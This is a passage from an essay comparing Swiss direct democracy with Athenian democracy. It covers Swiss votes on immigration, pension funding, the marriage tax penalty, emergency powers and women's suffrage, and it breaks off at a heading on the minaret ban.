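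The evidence that spending falls is stronger than the evidence on how much it falls. Lower spending is not necessarily better spending, since voters can also refuse to pay for things they need. The studies also concern votes in which citizens see the cost, whereas voters can use a federal initiative to grant a benefit without deciding who will pay for it. They did this in 2024, when they approved an extra pension payment, and in 2026 they rejected the tax increase meant to fund it.

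### What the Swiss are not asked

Swiss voters never decide the federal budget, whether to call up the army for active service or send troops on a peacekeeping mission, or what measures parliament takes to protect the country's security and neutrality. The Parlamentsdienste list these among the decisions that parliament takes alone. The government's ordinances do not go to a vote either, and courts try people accused of crimes.

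Two Swiss votes in 2026 concerned general rules about war. In September, 70 per cent of voters rejected a stricter definition of neutrality in the constitution. In November, 54.3 per cent accepted easier rules for exporting arms to 36 partner countries, even ones involved in a war. The government can still block a particular export, whereas in Athens the citizens would have voted on the shipment themselves.

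It is similar with punishment. In 2014, 63.5 per cent of voters decided that anyone convicted of sexual offences against children should never again work with minors. In 1923 only 11.01 per cent supported an initiative to place Swiss citizens who endangered internal security in protective custody. These were votes about how to treat a class of people, and no federal ballot has ever asked whether a named man should die. (Some municipalities did let residents vote on named applicants for citizenship, with results that a later section describes.)

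Some federal votes are on decisions more specific than a law. Opponents can force a vote on the licence for a nuclear plant, on many treaties and on major planning decisions. In 2020 voters approved the purchase of new fighter aircraft with 50.1 per cent of the vote. Even in these cases, there are years for debate before anything irreversible happens.

The constitution also limits what voters may propose. Parliament must declare an initiative void if it violates binding rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide, torture and wars of aggression. These rules would have kept the decree against Mytilene off a Swiss ballot. Parliament has so far declared four initiatives completely void and one partly void, on various grounds.

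If the Athenian Assembly had voted only on general rules, it would never have decided what to do about Mytilene, Sicily or the generals of Arginusae. The Swiss have voted on 693 proposals without a comparable disaster, but none required the kind of decision that the Athenians made badly. A fairer comparison is with the laws Athens made after 403 BC, which also set general rules, went through a slow procedure and gave critics much less to complain about. The Swiss record is good evidence that a large public can make general rules sensibly, but little evidence of how the same public would treat a rebellious city or a commander who had left men to drown.

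### Emergency powers

The Swiss system is slow, so the authorities have needed a way to act quickly. Between the world wars, parliament increasingly declared its economic measures urgent, which exempted them from referendums. In 1938 the Communist Party proposed abolishing the urgency clause, but only 15.22 per cent of voters agreed.

On 30 August 1939, two days before Germany invaded Poland, parliament gave the government full powers to protect the country's security and economy. The government then ruled largely by decree. It imposed taxes and rationing that voters could normally have challenged, and it gave up the last of its wartime powers only in 1952.

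Campaigners, mainly from French-speaking Switzerland, launched an initiative for a "return to direct democracy", which the government and parliament opposed. It passed on 11 September 1949 with 50.7 per cent of the vote, a margin of about 8,000 votes, and a narrow majority of cantons. The new rule still allowed parliament to bring a law into force at once but usually gave voters a say afterwards, so the result did not reverse that of 1938.

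Under the present version, a majority of all the members of each chamber can declare a law urgent, and the law must have an end date. If it lasts no more than a year, it does not go to a vote. If it lasts longer and the constitution already allows such a law, opponents can force a vote by collecting signatures. A longer law without a basis in the constitution must go to the voters and the cantons within a year. Either kind of longer law lapses after a year if the voters reject it or if a required vote does not take place in time.

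Parliament passed twenty urgent laws open to a later challenge between 2019 and 2023, compared with one in the previous four years. The Covid-19 pandemic was the main reason. The government first acted by ordinance in March 2020, without a vote of any kind, and parliament put many of the measures on a legal footing that September with the Covid-19 Act. Opponents forced three votes on the act and its extensions:

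| Date | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | 60.2 per cent |
| 28 November 2021 | 62.0 per cent |
| 18 June 2023 | 61.9 per cent |

By the second vote there were regular street protests against the certificate required to enter restaurants, and turnout reached almost 66 per cent. Support hardly changed in two years, although the measures restricted voters' daily lives. But the rules were already in force, so any preference for the status quo helped the government on these occasions.

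A vote held after the government has acted is useful only if it can still stop the action. In March 2023 the government used emergency ordinances to arrange the takeover of the bank Credit Suisse by its rival UBS, with federal guarantees of up to 109 billion francs. The guarantees were never put to a popular vote, and when the lower chamber of parliament refused to approve them a few weeks later, its refusal had no effect because the government had already committed the money.

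## The Swiss votes on immigration, 2014–2026

In February 2014 Swiss voters ordered the authorities to limit immigration with annual quotas. In December 2016 parliament passed a law to carry out the order, but left out the quotas. The Swiss People's Party, which had proposed them, called this a breach of the constitution. The party asked voters for something stricter in 2020 and again in 2026, and lost both times. The 2014 proposal had left open how much the Swiss would give up to control immigration. The three votes make more sense as one long decision on that question than as proof that the Swiss cannot stick to a policy.

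### The order of 9 February 2014

Switzerland is not in the European Union, but seven linked treaties, known as Bilaterals I, give its companies access to much of the EU's market. One of them, on free movement, lets EU citizens with a job live in Switzerland and gives the Swiss the same right in the EU. If either side ends one treaty, all seven lapse. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Popular initiative*, Switzerland's population has grown by about 1.7 million since free movement began in 2002, mainly because of immigration.

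The People's Party, the largest in parliament, launched its initiative "Against mass immigration" in 2011. Strasser (2019) summarises its terms in *Knappe Mehrheit nimmt Gefährdung der Bilateralen für Einwanderungsbremse in Kauf*. Switzerland was to control immigration itself, using annual ceilings and quotas that took account of the interests of the whole economy. It could not sign new treaties that conflicted with this, and had three years to renegotiate existing ones that did. If parliament had not passed a law by then, the government had to issue temporary rules by ordinance. The initiative made no provision for the EU refusing to renegotiate.

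The initiative passed by 1,463,854 votes to 1,444,552, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 580* (2014). The lead of 19,302 was less than half the number of blank and invalid ballots. Turnout was 56.6 per cent, so about 28 per cent of the electorate voted yes.

The cantons were less evenly divided, with 14.5 cantonal votes in favour and 8.5 against. (Six cantons have half a vote each.) The mostly French-speaking cantons in the west all voted no, as did Zurich, Basel-City and Zug, though Zug did so by only fifty votes. Ticino, on the Italian border, voted 68.2 per cent in favour. Yes votes there outnumbered no votes by about 44,000, so without Ticino the initiative would have lost the national vote by nearly 25,000.

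### How the yes side caught up

Support for an initiative usually falls during the campaign, but this time it rose. The first poll for the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation found 37 per cent in favour and 55 per cent against, and the second found 43 and 50. Sciarini, Nai and Tresch (2014), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 9. Februar 2014*, found the same trend when they asked people after the vote when they had made up their minds:

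| When voters decided | Share of voters | Share of these who voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 46 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Three to six weeks before | 26 per cent | 57 per cent |
| One or two weeks before | 20 per cent | 56 per cent |
| In the last week | 8 per cent | 66 per cent |

The initiative would probably have failed if voters who decided in the last week had split evenly. That estimate rests on only about ninety respondents, but the result was so close that a small number of votes could have changed it. About 11 per cent of yes voters said their main reason was to protest or send a signal. If even a tenth of them voted yes because they expected the initiative to lose anyway, their votes decided the outcome.

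Nearly three-quarters of voters had made up their minds at least three weeks before the vote, so the late deciders do not prove that the electorate acted on impulse. Voters also understood the proposal. When Sciarini and colleagues asked what it was about, 51 per cent mentioned quotas and another 39 per cent a limit on immigration. Opponents understood it the same way. On the evening of the vote, economiesuisse, the main business federation, published a statement titled "Swiss electorate demands the return of quotas" (*Schweizer Stimmvolk verlangt Wiedereinführung von Kontingenten*, 2014).

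### The European Union refuses

Within days, the Swiss government told Croatia, which had joined the EU the year before, that Switzerland could no longer sign the agreement extending free movement to Croatians. The EU then suspended talks on Switzerland's place in its research programme, Horizon 2020, and its student exchange programme, Erasmus+. In July 2014 it formally refused to renegotiate free movement. Swiss researchers regained part of their access later that year, but the EU did not change its position on free movement. After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, the EU had even less reason to make an exception for a non-member.

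Parliament chose to keep the treaties rather than introduce quotas and risk losing all seven. Under the law of 16 December 2016, employers filling a job in an occupation with high unemployment must first notify the public job centres. The centres propose registered jobseekers, and employers must interview the suitable ones but need not hire them or explain a rejection. The lower chamber passed the law by 98 votes to 67, with 33 abstentions. Switzerland ratified the Croatian agreement the same day and rejoined the research programme in full in January 2017.

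Supporters of the law argued that the new article required them to consider the interests of the whole economy, and that voters had approved free movement or its extension in 2000, 2005 and 2009. But the article made the economy's interests a guide to how large the quotas should be, not a reason to have none. The People's Party had collected 135,557 signatures to go beyond the quotas Switzerland already had for workers from outside Europe.

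### Two votes that never took place

Voters could have settled the matter in 2017. A citizens' committee had submitted more than 100,000 signatures for an initiative, called RASA from the German for "out of the dead end", to delete the new article from the constitution. The government and parliament opposed it, arguing that they should respect the 2014 result. The government considered a counter-proposal to reconcile the article with the treaties, but dropped it in April 2017. The committee withdrew its initiative that December because it thought the new law had saved the treaties.

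Opponents could also have forced an optional referendum on the law. The People's Party had more than enough members to collect the signatures but chose not to, because defeating the law would not have brought in the quotas. Nenad Stojanović, a Social Democrat who supported the law, began collecting signatures so that the people could have the last word, but he did not get enough.

So the Swiss had no equivalent of the second day's debate on Mytilene. If RASA had gone to a vote, a yes would have repealed the constitutional article adopted in 2014, and a no would have made it much harder for parliament to keep ignoring the quotas. Both camps had reason to fear the result. The article is still in the constitution, and Switzerland has never applied its quotas to EU citizens.

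### Stricter proposals in 2014, 2020 and 2026

In November 2014, before parliament had acted on the February vote, voters considered a stricter initiative from Ecopop, an environmental group that wanted to limit net immigration to 0.2 per cent of the population a year. According to Swissvotes, a database of federal votes, some backers argued that the authorities could be expected not to carry out the February vote as hoped. Nearly three-quarters of voters rejected the Ecopop initiative. The pollster Claude Longchamp, quoted by stol.it, thought it mattered that the People's Party had not supported it, although seven of the party's cantonal branches did.

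The party's "limitation initiative" came to a vote on 27 September 2020. This time the text set out what would happen if the EU refused to agree. The government would have had twelve months to negotiate an end to free movement and, if it failed, another thirty days to give notice terminating the agreement. Turnout was 59.5 per cent, and 61.7 per cent voted no. Only the cantons of Schwyz, Glarus, Ticino and Appenzell Innerrhoden voted in favour.

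The "No to 10 million" initiative, put to a vote on 14 June 2026, would have required Switzerland to keep its permanent population below ten million until 2050. If the population reached 9.5 million, the authorities would have had to act, above all on asylum and family reunification, and seek exemptions from treaties that increased the population. If it exceeded ten million, they would have had to end those treaties, including free movement after two years. The population was about 9.1 million at the time, so voters could support the initiative and hope that Switzerland would never have to end the treaties. The party called ending free movement a last resort.

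| Vote | Main demand | What would happen to free movement | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Annual quotas | Renegotiate within three years | 50.3 per cent |
| November 2014 (Ecopop) | Net immigration of 0.2 per cent a year at most | Change the treaty within four years, or end it | 25.9 per cent |
| September 2020 | Independent control of immigration | End it within about thirteen months | 38.3 per cent |
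| June 2026 | Fewer than ten million residents until 2050 | End it if the population stayed too high | 45.2 per cent |

Voters rejected the 2026 initiative by 1,808,916 votes to 1,492,603, on a turnout of 58.9 per cent, according to IamExpat's *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote* (2026). The cantons also rejected it, by 13 to 10. Bern, Lucerne, Schaffhausen, Graubünden and Basel-Landschaft, which had all voted yes in 2014, voted no in 2026, according to blue News' *Three factors will decide the vote*.

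The Swiss People's Party lost in 2026 with nearly 29,000 more yes votes than it had received when it won in 2014. The electorate had grown in the meantime, but the no vote rose far more than the yes vote, by about 364,000. The party kept roughly its earlier level of support, while more of its opponents turned out.

### Whether parliament disobeyed

On one reading, the people gave a binding order in 2014 and parliament disregarded it. On the other, parliament found a moderate way to carry out the order, and voters approved that choice when they rejected the later initiatives.

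The wording of the article strongly supports the charge of disobedience. It called for quotas, most voters knew this, and the law contained none. Sciarini and colleagues provide evidence against the possible defence that voters had not understood the consequences of quotas. They found that 82 per cent of yes voters agreed that Switzerland must risk the EU treaties if controlling immigration required it, and concluded that better information about the risk would have changed the votes of fewer than one supporter in ten.

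The 82 per cent is probably too high. 42 per cent of no voters also agreed that Switzerland must take the risk, although their own campaign had mainly been about protecting the treaties. Sciarini and colleagues suspect that some of them meant only that the risk existed, and some yes voters may have meant the same. It was also easy for yes voters to tell an interviewer, after winning, that they would have accepted the consequences. Half of them did not believe that the initiative endangered the treaties, though they said they would take the risk.

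Even taken at face value, these answers do not show that a majority wanted quotas at the risk of losing the treaties. Among yes voters with an opinion on both questions, 14 per cent were unwilling to risk the treaties. The remaining 86 per cent come to roughly 43 per cent of everyone who voted, which is close to the 45 per cent who supported the party in 2026 and not far above the 38 per cent of 2020. The 2014 majority seems to have depended on people who wanted quotas but expected to keep the treaties.

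The later results therefore support parliament's guess about what voters would be willing to give up. They are weaker evidence that voters approved of the law, because they never voted on it, and a person could vote against ending free movement in 2020 while still wanting the government to press the EU for quotas.

gfs.bern's survey after the 2026 vote supports the same conclusion. Only 24 per cent of no voters gave relations with other countries as their main reason, while 44 per cent objected to the initiative itself because they thought it inhumane, too extreme or no solution to the problem. Among all voters, 67 per cent agreed that Switzerland must not endanger its treaties with the EU, and 56 per cent agreed that it needed to control and reduce immigration to curb crime. At least 23 per cent must have agreed with both statements, and no law can fully satisfy these voters unless the EU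 changes its position.

Parliament violated the 2014 initiative as written, but it was probably right that most voters would not accept the consequences of carrying it out. Its decision would have been much easier to justify if it had put that choice to voters, for instance through the counter-proposal that the government abandoned. The Swiss are due to vote by 2028 on a new set of EU agreements, which will come closer to giving them that choice directly.

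### The People's Party as campaigner

The People's Party has often campaigned like a demagogue. In 2014 one of its posters showed black boots trampling across a Swiss flag. Another showed an apple tree whose roots were strangling the country. The party took the apple tree from the business federation, which had long used one to advertise the benefits of the EU treaties. The party's 2026 posters were fairly moderate, but it also used xenophobic and inflammatory language online and in a leaflet sent to every household, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from Switzerland’s population cap vote* (2026).

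The effect of this advertising is hard to determine. Sciarini and colleagues found no link in 2014 between using posters as a source of information and how people voted. They found that 62 per cent of those who had used mailings sent to every household voted yes, compared with 48 per cent of the rest. But people who already agreed with the party were more likely to read its mailings, and the link became much weaker once they allowed for political outlook.

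The party's opponents had more money. Strasser reports that nearly four-fifths of the newspaper advertisements in 2014 urged a no vote. In 2026 the two sides declared more than 15 million francs, the most since disclosure became compulsory. According to blue News, just under 9 million came from the no side and about 6.4 million from the yes side. The better-funded side lost the first vote and won the second, so spending alone explains neither result. The opponents used fear too, warning of "chaos" and of a Swiss Brexit.

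The party says it speaks for people whom the rest of the political class ignores, and the 2014 vote is good evidence for this. Nobody outside its parliamentary group voted for the initiative in either chamber. It lost by 54 votes to 140 in the lower chamber and 5 to 37 in the upper, but a majority of the public accepted it. The gap was smaller in 2026, but that year's initiative still won a much larger share of voters than of members of parliament. People who felt close to no party narrowly favoured it. gfs.bern found that even among those who voted no, 62 per cent thought population growth was overloading housing, transport, schools and hospitals.

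The Swiss People's Party may have been right about a neglected problem, but in 2014 it misled voters about the remedy by telling them that quotas were compatible with the EU treaties. This proved wrong when the EU refused to renegotiate. The claim did more damage than the boots on the party's posters, because it let people vote for control of immigration without choosing what to give up for it. Alcibiades had similarly made the Sicilian expedition look safe. Left-wing critics add that the party complains about crowded trains and high rents but votes in parliament against spending on transport and affordable housing.

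The attempt to present the 2026 initiative as environmental policy seems to have convinced hardly anyone. The initiative was officially called the "Sustainability Initiative", but only 5 per cent of its supporters gave protecting natural resources as their main reason, and 3 per cent gave sustainability. Most cited immigration or the effects of population growth.

Swiss voters have also often rejected proposals from the Swiss People's Party, which was free to campaign for them. They approved the ban on new minarets that it backed in 2009, and 52.9 per cent voted for its initiative to deport foreign criminals in 2010. When parliament let judges make exceptions in cases of hardship, the party accused it of ignoring the people and proposed writing much stricter rules into the constitution. In February 2016, 58.9 per cent of voters rejected that proposal. In 2018, about two-thirds rejected the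 party's initiative to place the constitution above international treaties.

The People's Party risks far less than the Athenian demagogues whom Finley defended. It holds two of the seven seats in the Swiss government and can campaign against the government's advice without giving them up. It used the mass immigration initiative in its 2011 election campaign, before it had submitted the signatures, and the 2026 vote let it return to immigration, its favourite subject, sixteen months before the next federal election. A party in that position has reason to propose initiatives it expects to lose.

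## Swiss votes on pensions and marriage tax

The 2014 initiative let voters demand immigration quotas without deciding what to give up for them. Ten years later, another initiative similarly let them demand higher state pensions without deciding how to pay for them, and voters later rejected a tax rise that would have covered part of the cost. The long dispute over taxing married couples raises a different problem, because voters narrowly rejected a proposal in 2016 after the government had understated how many couples it would help.

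### The thirteenth pension payment

The initiative added a thirteenth monthly payment to the state old-age pension. On 3 March 2024, 58.3 per cent of voters and 15 cantons accepted it, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Die Initiative für eine 13. AHV-Rente und ihre Umsetzung*, which notes that the text did not settle how to fund the payment. The Swiss government had offered no counter-proposal (Bundesrat 2022), so the ballot contained no alternative that included a tax. On the same day, voters rejected an initiative to raise the retirement age.

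Pensioners were due to receive the first extra payment in December 2026. cash's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird Volk und Ständen abgelehnt* puts its cost at nearly 4.3 billion francs. ABC Color's *El pueblo rechaza en Suiza un aumento del IVA* (2026) gives 4 billion, rising to 4.5 billion in 2030 and 5.4 billion in 2040 as the population ages. The federal budget covers 20.2 per cent of all state pension spending. The Bundesrat wanted to lower that share to 18.7 per cent so that the federal budget would contribute nothing to the new payment, but parliament refused.

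For the rest, the government had suggested higher wage contributions, alone or combined with value-added tax (VAT). After a long argument parliament chose VAT alone. The standard rate would have risen from 8.1 to 8.5 per cent, in 2028 at the earliest, and brought in about 1.4 billion francs a year. If that yield had stayed the same until 2030, the sums for that year would have been:

| Billion francs in 2030 | With the VAT rise | Without it |
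|---|---|---|
| Cost of the thirteenth payment | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Federal share | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| VAT rise | 1.4 | 0 |
| Left for the pension system's other income and reserves | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Even a yes vote would therefore have left nearly half the cost without new funding. On 29 November 2026, 55.2 per cent of voters rejected the proposal, as did every canton except Basel-City and Neuchâtel. Pensioners will keep the payment, and the pension fund's reserves will shrink faster.

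### How majorities can conflict

It looks as if the Swiss voted themselves a benefit and then declined to pay for it. But a public can do this even if none of its members wants something for nothing. Suppose that 100 people vote on an extra pension and then, separately, on three ways of paying for it:

| Voters | Extra pension | Higher VAT | Higher wage contributions | Cuts in other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
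| 20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 40 | No | No | No | No |
| Result | Accepted, 60 to 40 | Rejected, 80 to 20 | Rejected, 80 to 20 | Rejected, 80 to 20 |

Every supporter of the pension is willing to pay for it in some way. The 40 opponents reject all three methods because they hope that a shortage of money will force parliament to reconsider. (Before the real vote, according to cash's *Laut Hochrechnung wird AHV-Finanzierung mit 55 Prozent abgelehnt*, supporters of the VAT rise accused its opponents of wanting to push the pension system into deficit to force a higher retirement age.)

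These votes do not show whether the 60 supporters would accept a pension funded by a method other than their favourite. If they would all rather have the pension than not, however the state pays for it, a ballot combining the pension with any one of the three methods would pass by 60 to 40. The separate funding votes would then have failed only because each group supported just its favourite method. If each supporter would rather go without the pension than pay for it in a way he dislikes, every complete package would fail by 80 to 20, and the pension won its majority only because the ballot did not specify how it would be funded.

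In 2026 the parties divided roughly as follows over how to fund the payment. The People's Party wanted to use savings. The Liberals (FDP) said a higher VAT would hurt households and small firms, and wanted structural changes to the pension system, possibly including a higher retirement age. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the Centre Party and the trade unions backed the VAT rise. After its defeat, a union representative suggested wage contributions or more federal money instead. Many voters may simply dislike taxes, even if their party has coherent reasons for its position.

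A voter would be inconsistent if he wanted the pension, rejected every way of paying for it, including spending the reserves, and also refused to give it up. The official results cannot show how many such voters there are. If the same people had voted on both occasions, between 13.5 and 55.2 per cent of them must have backed the pension and rejected the tax, which is too wide a range to be much use. Some people who had voted for the pension may also have stayed at home in November 2026, when turnout was only 48.3 per cent, according to Entrevue's *Le 13e mois de l’AVS en suspens* (2026).

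Researchers could design a better survey by following the same people from one vote to the next. They would ask how people voted each time, state the cost, and have them rank complete packages, including "no extra payment". Voters who ranked a funded package above no extra payment would be consistent, even if they had voted against funding it through VAT. So would those who had supported the payment in 2024 but now ranked "no extra payment" first, because they would have changed their minds. If many people refused to choose any package, the critics would have a good case. Parliament could also learn which of two funding methods voters prefer by putting both on the same ballot.

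An earlier vote suggests that most Swiss voters will pay more VAT for pensions under some conditions. In September 2022, 55.1 per cent accepted a rise for this purpose, also of 0.4 points on the standard rate, according to the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) judgment *151 I 225* (2024). Parliament had tied the rise to a law that raised women's retirement age to match men's, and if either had failed, both would have. Voters could therefore see a tax rise and a saving that together covered most of the cost. The link also meant that voters who wanted only the tax rise could not choose it alone, and the retirement age law passed with just 50.5 per cent. Four years later the Liberals could exploit a public debate about purchasing power, so the lack of such a link may not be the only reason for the different result.

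Parliament expects to debate the next pension reform from the spring of 2027. Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, the minister responsible, had warned before the vote that a no would put benefit cuts and a higher retirement age up for discussion.

### The miscounted couples

Switzerland taxes married couples on their combined income. Since tax rates rise with income, spouses who both work can owe more federal tax than an unmarried couple who earn the same. The Christian Democrats, since succeeded by the Centre Party, backed an initiative to forbid this "marriage penalty". Voters rejected it on 28 February 2016 by 1,664,224 to 1,609,152, although most cantons accepted it.

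In the official booklet sent to every voter before the vote, the government said the penalty affected about 80,000 two-earner couples and many retired ones. In June 2018 it announced that the number of two-earner couples was about 454,000. Tax officials had left couples with children out of the count but had included them when estimating the cost of reform at 1.2 to 2.3 billion francs a year. This made the initiative look like an expensive favour to a small group. Divided among 80,000 couples, the cost was 15,000 to 29,000 francs per couple a year. Divided among all the couples affected, including some 250,000 retired couples, it was about 1,700 to 3,300 francs.

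Swiss voters got their wrong figure from their own government, whereas the Athenians had been deceived by another city, Egesta, about its silver. On 10 April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result of the marriage tax vote, the first annulment of a federal vote, according to Swissvotes.

### What the court required

A complaint made long after a vote must meet a stricter standard than one made at the time. *1C_338/2018* (2019), a ruling by the Tribunal fédéral (Bundesgericht in German), requires such a complaint to rest on facts that existed on the day of the vote but that the complainant could not have raised then. The government argued that the figure of 454,000 couples was a new fact because it came from a new method of estimation. The court disagreed because the complaint was about what voters had read in 2016, and the couples had existed then regardless of how officials counted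 them.

The court found that the government had misinformed voters in three ways. The number was wrong. The booklet presented it as a fact when it was an unreliable estimate, and the word "about" suggested only that it had been rounded. The number also came from 2001 data, which officials knew to be out of date. The government said it had avoided updating the figure partly to keep different reform plans comparable, but the booklet discussed no other plans.

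A late annulment requires more than a serious error. The court also weighs how close the result was, how much the error could have influenced it, and how far people have come to rely on the decision. In 2016 the outcome would have changed if 27,537 of those who voted no, or about one in sixty, had voted yes. The court required only that the error could have influenced the outcome, not proof that this many people would have voted differently. Because voters had rejected the initiative, there was no new law for anyone to rely on.

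The government objected that many people had voted no for another reason. The initiative would also have defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman, and opponents had warned that this would stand in the way of same-sex couples, according to Swissinfo's *Court decision sparks party debate on same-sex marriage*. The court refused to let a survey of voters' motives decide the matter, which seems right given the small margin. Even if the definition of marriage was the main reason for most of the no votes, the false figure could still have accounted for the one in sixty that decided the result.

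### Individual taxation in 2026

In 2019 the court cleared the way for a second vote, but it never took place because the initiative's committee withdrew the proposal. In October 2020 the court ruled, in Bundesgericht's *147 I 206* (2020), that the committee was entitled to do so.

Voters returned to the subject on 8 March 2026, when 54.2 per cent approved a law that taxes spouses separately. Eight months later they voted on a Centre Party proposal to require joint taxation in the constitution, with no penalty for being married, which would have contradicted the new law. According to Libnanews' *Schweiz* (2026), 58.9 per cent voted no, as did cantons holding 20.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. Separate taxation is due to take effect by 2032.

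The heavier defeat in 2026 does not show that an accurate count would have left the 2016 result unchanged, because voters faced a different choice. In 2016 a no vote left the marriage penalty in place, but by November 2026 opponents of the penalty could vote no and rely on the law passed in March to abolish it.

### The pension forecasts of 2022

In August 2024 the Federal Social Insurance Office announced that two faulty formulas had made its pension forecasts too gloomy. Two weeks before the vote on women's retirement age, it had published a paper called "reliable financial outlook" (BSV's *AHV 21* (2022)). The measure passed by only 31,195 votes, and the Greens and women from the Social Democrats asked the court to annul the vote. An outside inquiry later concluded that the formulas contained no errors but that the office had not built them into its model carefully enough (Töny 2024).

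Voters had read in the official booklet that the pension system would need about 18.5 billion francs over ten years. Experts then ran three new models on 2022 data, of which two gave roughly 10 billion and the third 20 billion. In December 2024 the Federal Supreme Court criticised the booklet for giving a single figure without explaining that it was a projection. The government conceded that 15 billion, give or take 5 billion, might have been better. The judges unanimously let the result stand, but left open whether the error had seriously violated voters' rights.

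They compared the case with the only two federal votes the court had reviewed in this way before:

| Vote | Figure given to voters | Later figure | Result of the vote | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tax reform, 2008 | Estimated loss of tax revenue | Ten times as much | Accepted | Serious error, but the vote stands |
| Marriage penalty, 2016 | 80,000 two-earner couples | 454,000 | Rejected | Annulled |
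| Pensions, 2022 | 18.5 billion francs needed | 10 to 20 billion | Accepted | Seriousness left open; the vote stands |

The court had good reason to treat a forecast differently from a count. Voters can be expected to know that nobody can predict ten years of wages, births and immigration exactly, and the published figure was within the range of the new models. The court was less convincing when it called the error small because the amount was less than 2 per cent of annual pension spending. Voters were deciding how to close a gap, and on two of the three models the government had overstated that gap by 85 per cent. The booklet expected the VAT rise to bring in 12.4 billion francs by 2032. If the system needed only 10 billion, the tax would have covered it without the higher retirement age for women. On the third model, both measures together would have fallen short.

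Legal certainty counted heavily against annulment. Shops had charged the higher VAT since January 2024, some people had already cut their hours or left jobs under the new pension rules, and the tax could not lawfully continue without the change to women's retirement age. These are strong practical reasons, but they make the court's test lopsided. A false figure that helps pass a law is harder to correct than one that helps defeat a proposal, because people soon start to depend on the law. The NZZ opinion piece *AHV-Abstimmung vor dem Bundesgericht* (2024) complained that most of the judges spoke in open court as if the vote ought to be repeated, then said they had to let it stand. The retirement age for women began to rise on 1 January 2025, less than three weeks after the ruling.

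## Swiss votes on women's suffrage, minarets and citizenship

The Federal Supreme Court let the 2022 pension vote stand largely because people had already arranged their lives around it. Respect for settled arrangements is harder to defend when they are unjust. Voters who reject most proposals for change will reject some that would have corrected an injustice, and the people it harms may have no vote. Swiss women could not vote in federal matters until 1971. Foreigners still cannot, though their neighbours used to vote on which of them could become Swiss.

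### Men vote on women's suffrage

Women in Zurich first demanded the vote in 1868, according to Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*. Granting it nationally required a constitutional amendment, on which only men could vote. Some women went to court instead, arguing that the constitution's "Swiss citizens" already included them. The Federal Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1923, in 1928 and again in 1957, when 1,414 women from French-speaking Switzerland brought a complaint. The court held that year that the constitution's framers had clearly not meant to include women, and that any change was a matter for the democratic process.

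Swiss men were slow to give women the vote. Conservatives in the 1930s made the housewife central to their idea of a model society, and between 1946 and 1951 voters in eight cantons rejected women's suffrage, according to the Swiss Parliament's history. The government concluded in 1951 that a federal vote would be premature. It then tried to make civil protection service compulsory for women, at the height of the Cold War, and women's organisations objected. The dispute helped to bring suffrage to a federal vote in February 1959. It was rejected by 66.9 per cent of voters, and only the cantons of Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel approved it, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021).

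Nobody knows how women would have voted. If as many women as men had taken part, 66.9 per cent of them would have had to support the amendment for it to reach half of all votes. Some women did oppose women's suffrage. When the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden asked its women in 1969, 1,359 were against it and 1,093 were for it. But a woman who does not want to vote can stay at home, so her opinion is a poor reason to deny other women the vote.

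On 7 February 1971, twelve years after Swiss men had rejected women's suffrage, 65.7 per cent of them voted for it. By then men in nine cantons had already admitted women to cantonal votes, beginning with Vaud in 1959, according to Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). Many of these men had therefore seen it work. In 1968 the government had also planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation on women's suffrage, but women's organisations protested and the Council of Europe refused the exception. It is hard to tell how much the cantons' experience or the pressure from abroad mattered, since younger men were also replacing older ones.

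Switzerland gave women the vote 53 years after Germany, 52 after Austria, 27 after France and 26 after Italy. The referendum explains only part of that gap. Germany and Austria extended the vote after they lost the First World War and their emperors fell, and France and Italy did so near the end of the Second, while Switzerland went through no such upheaval. Swiss governments also waited a long time before putting the question to voters, although repeated refusals in the cantons gave them a reason to wait. The referendum most clearly caused the last twelve years of delay, because voters in 1959 rejected an amendment that parliament had approved. Even that delay may not be entirely the voters' doing, since members of parliament risk little by supporting a reform they expect the public to reject.

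### Appenzell Innerrhoden

The 1971 amendment left each canton to decide who could vote in cantonal matters. Within two years, all of them had given women the vote except Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. Ausserrhoden did so in April 1989 after a close vote, according to Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017).

Innerrhoden was slower than Glarus to give women the vote because support for it was weaker there, not because men who favoured the change had to show it in front of their neighbours at an open-air assembly. Glarus also votes in the open, and women there got the vote in 1971, as Swissinfo's *Where democracy springs eternal* notes.

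The men of Innerrhoden voted against women's suffrage in 1973 and again in 1982. The question did not come up again until a resident, Theresia Rohner, complained to the Federal Supreme Court. Minutes in the Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden's *Standeskommission Protokolle und Akten 1989* (1989) show the cantonal government discussing whether to announce a new vote. The government thought the announcement might stop Rohner's complaint or persuade the court to take its time.

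In April 1990 the men again voted against women's suffrage, by about three to two, although the cantonal parliament had unanimously recommended a yes, according to the Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden's *Einführung des Frauenstimmrechtes (1990)*. Forty-nine men and 53 women challenged the decision in court. Another 1,185 men, out of about 4,500 entitled to vote, signed a new initiative. The cantonal parliament refused to call a special assembly to consider it, but on 26 November it unanimously urged the next regular assembly to accept it. The court's ruling the following day made the initiative unnecessary.

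The judges held that the words for "citizens" in the cantonal constitution now included women. In 1957 the court had rejected much the same reading of the federal constitution, but in 1981 Swiss men and women voted to add a guarantee of equality between the sexes to that constitution. The canton relied on the 1971 exception for cantonal elections. The court answered that this exception could not override the later guarantee, and that the canton had had nine years to adapt. The court therefore overruled the men of one canton by enforcing a rule that the national electorate had approved.

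A woman who was twenty at the time of the 1959 vote could not vote on federal questions until she was about thirty-two. If she lived in Innerrhoden, she could not vote in her canton's assembly until she was about fifty-two.

### The minaret ban

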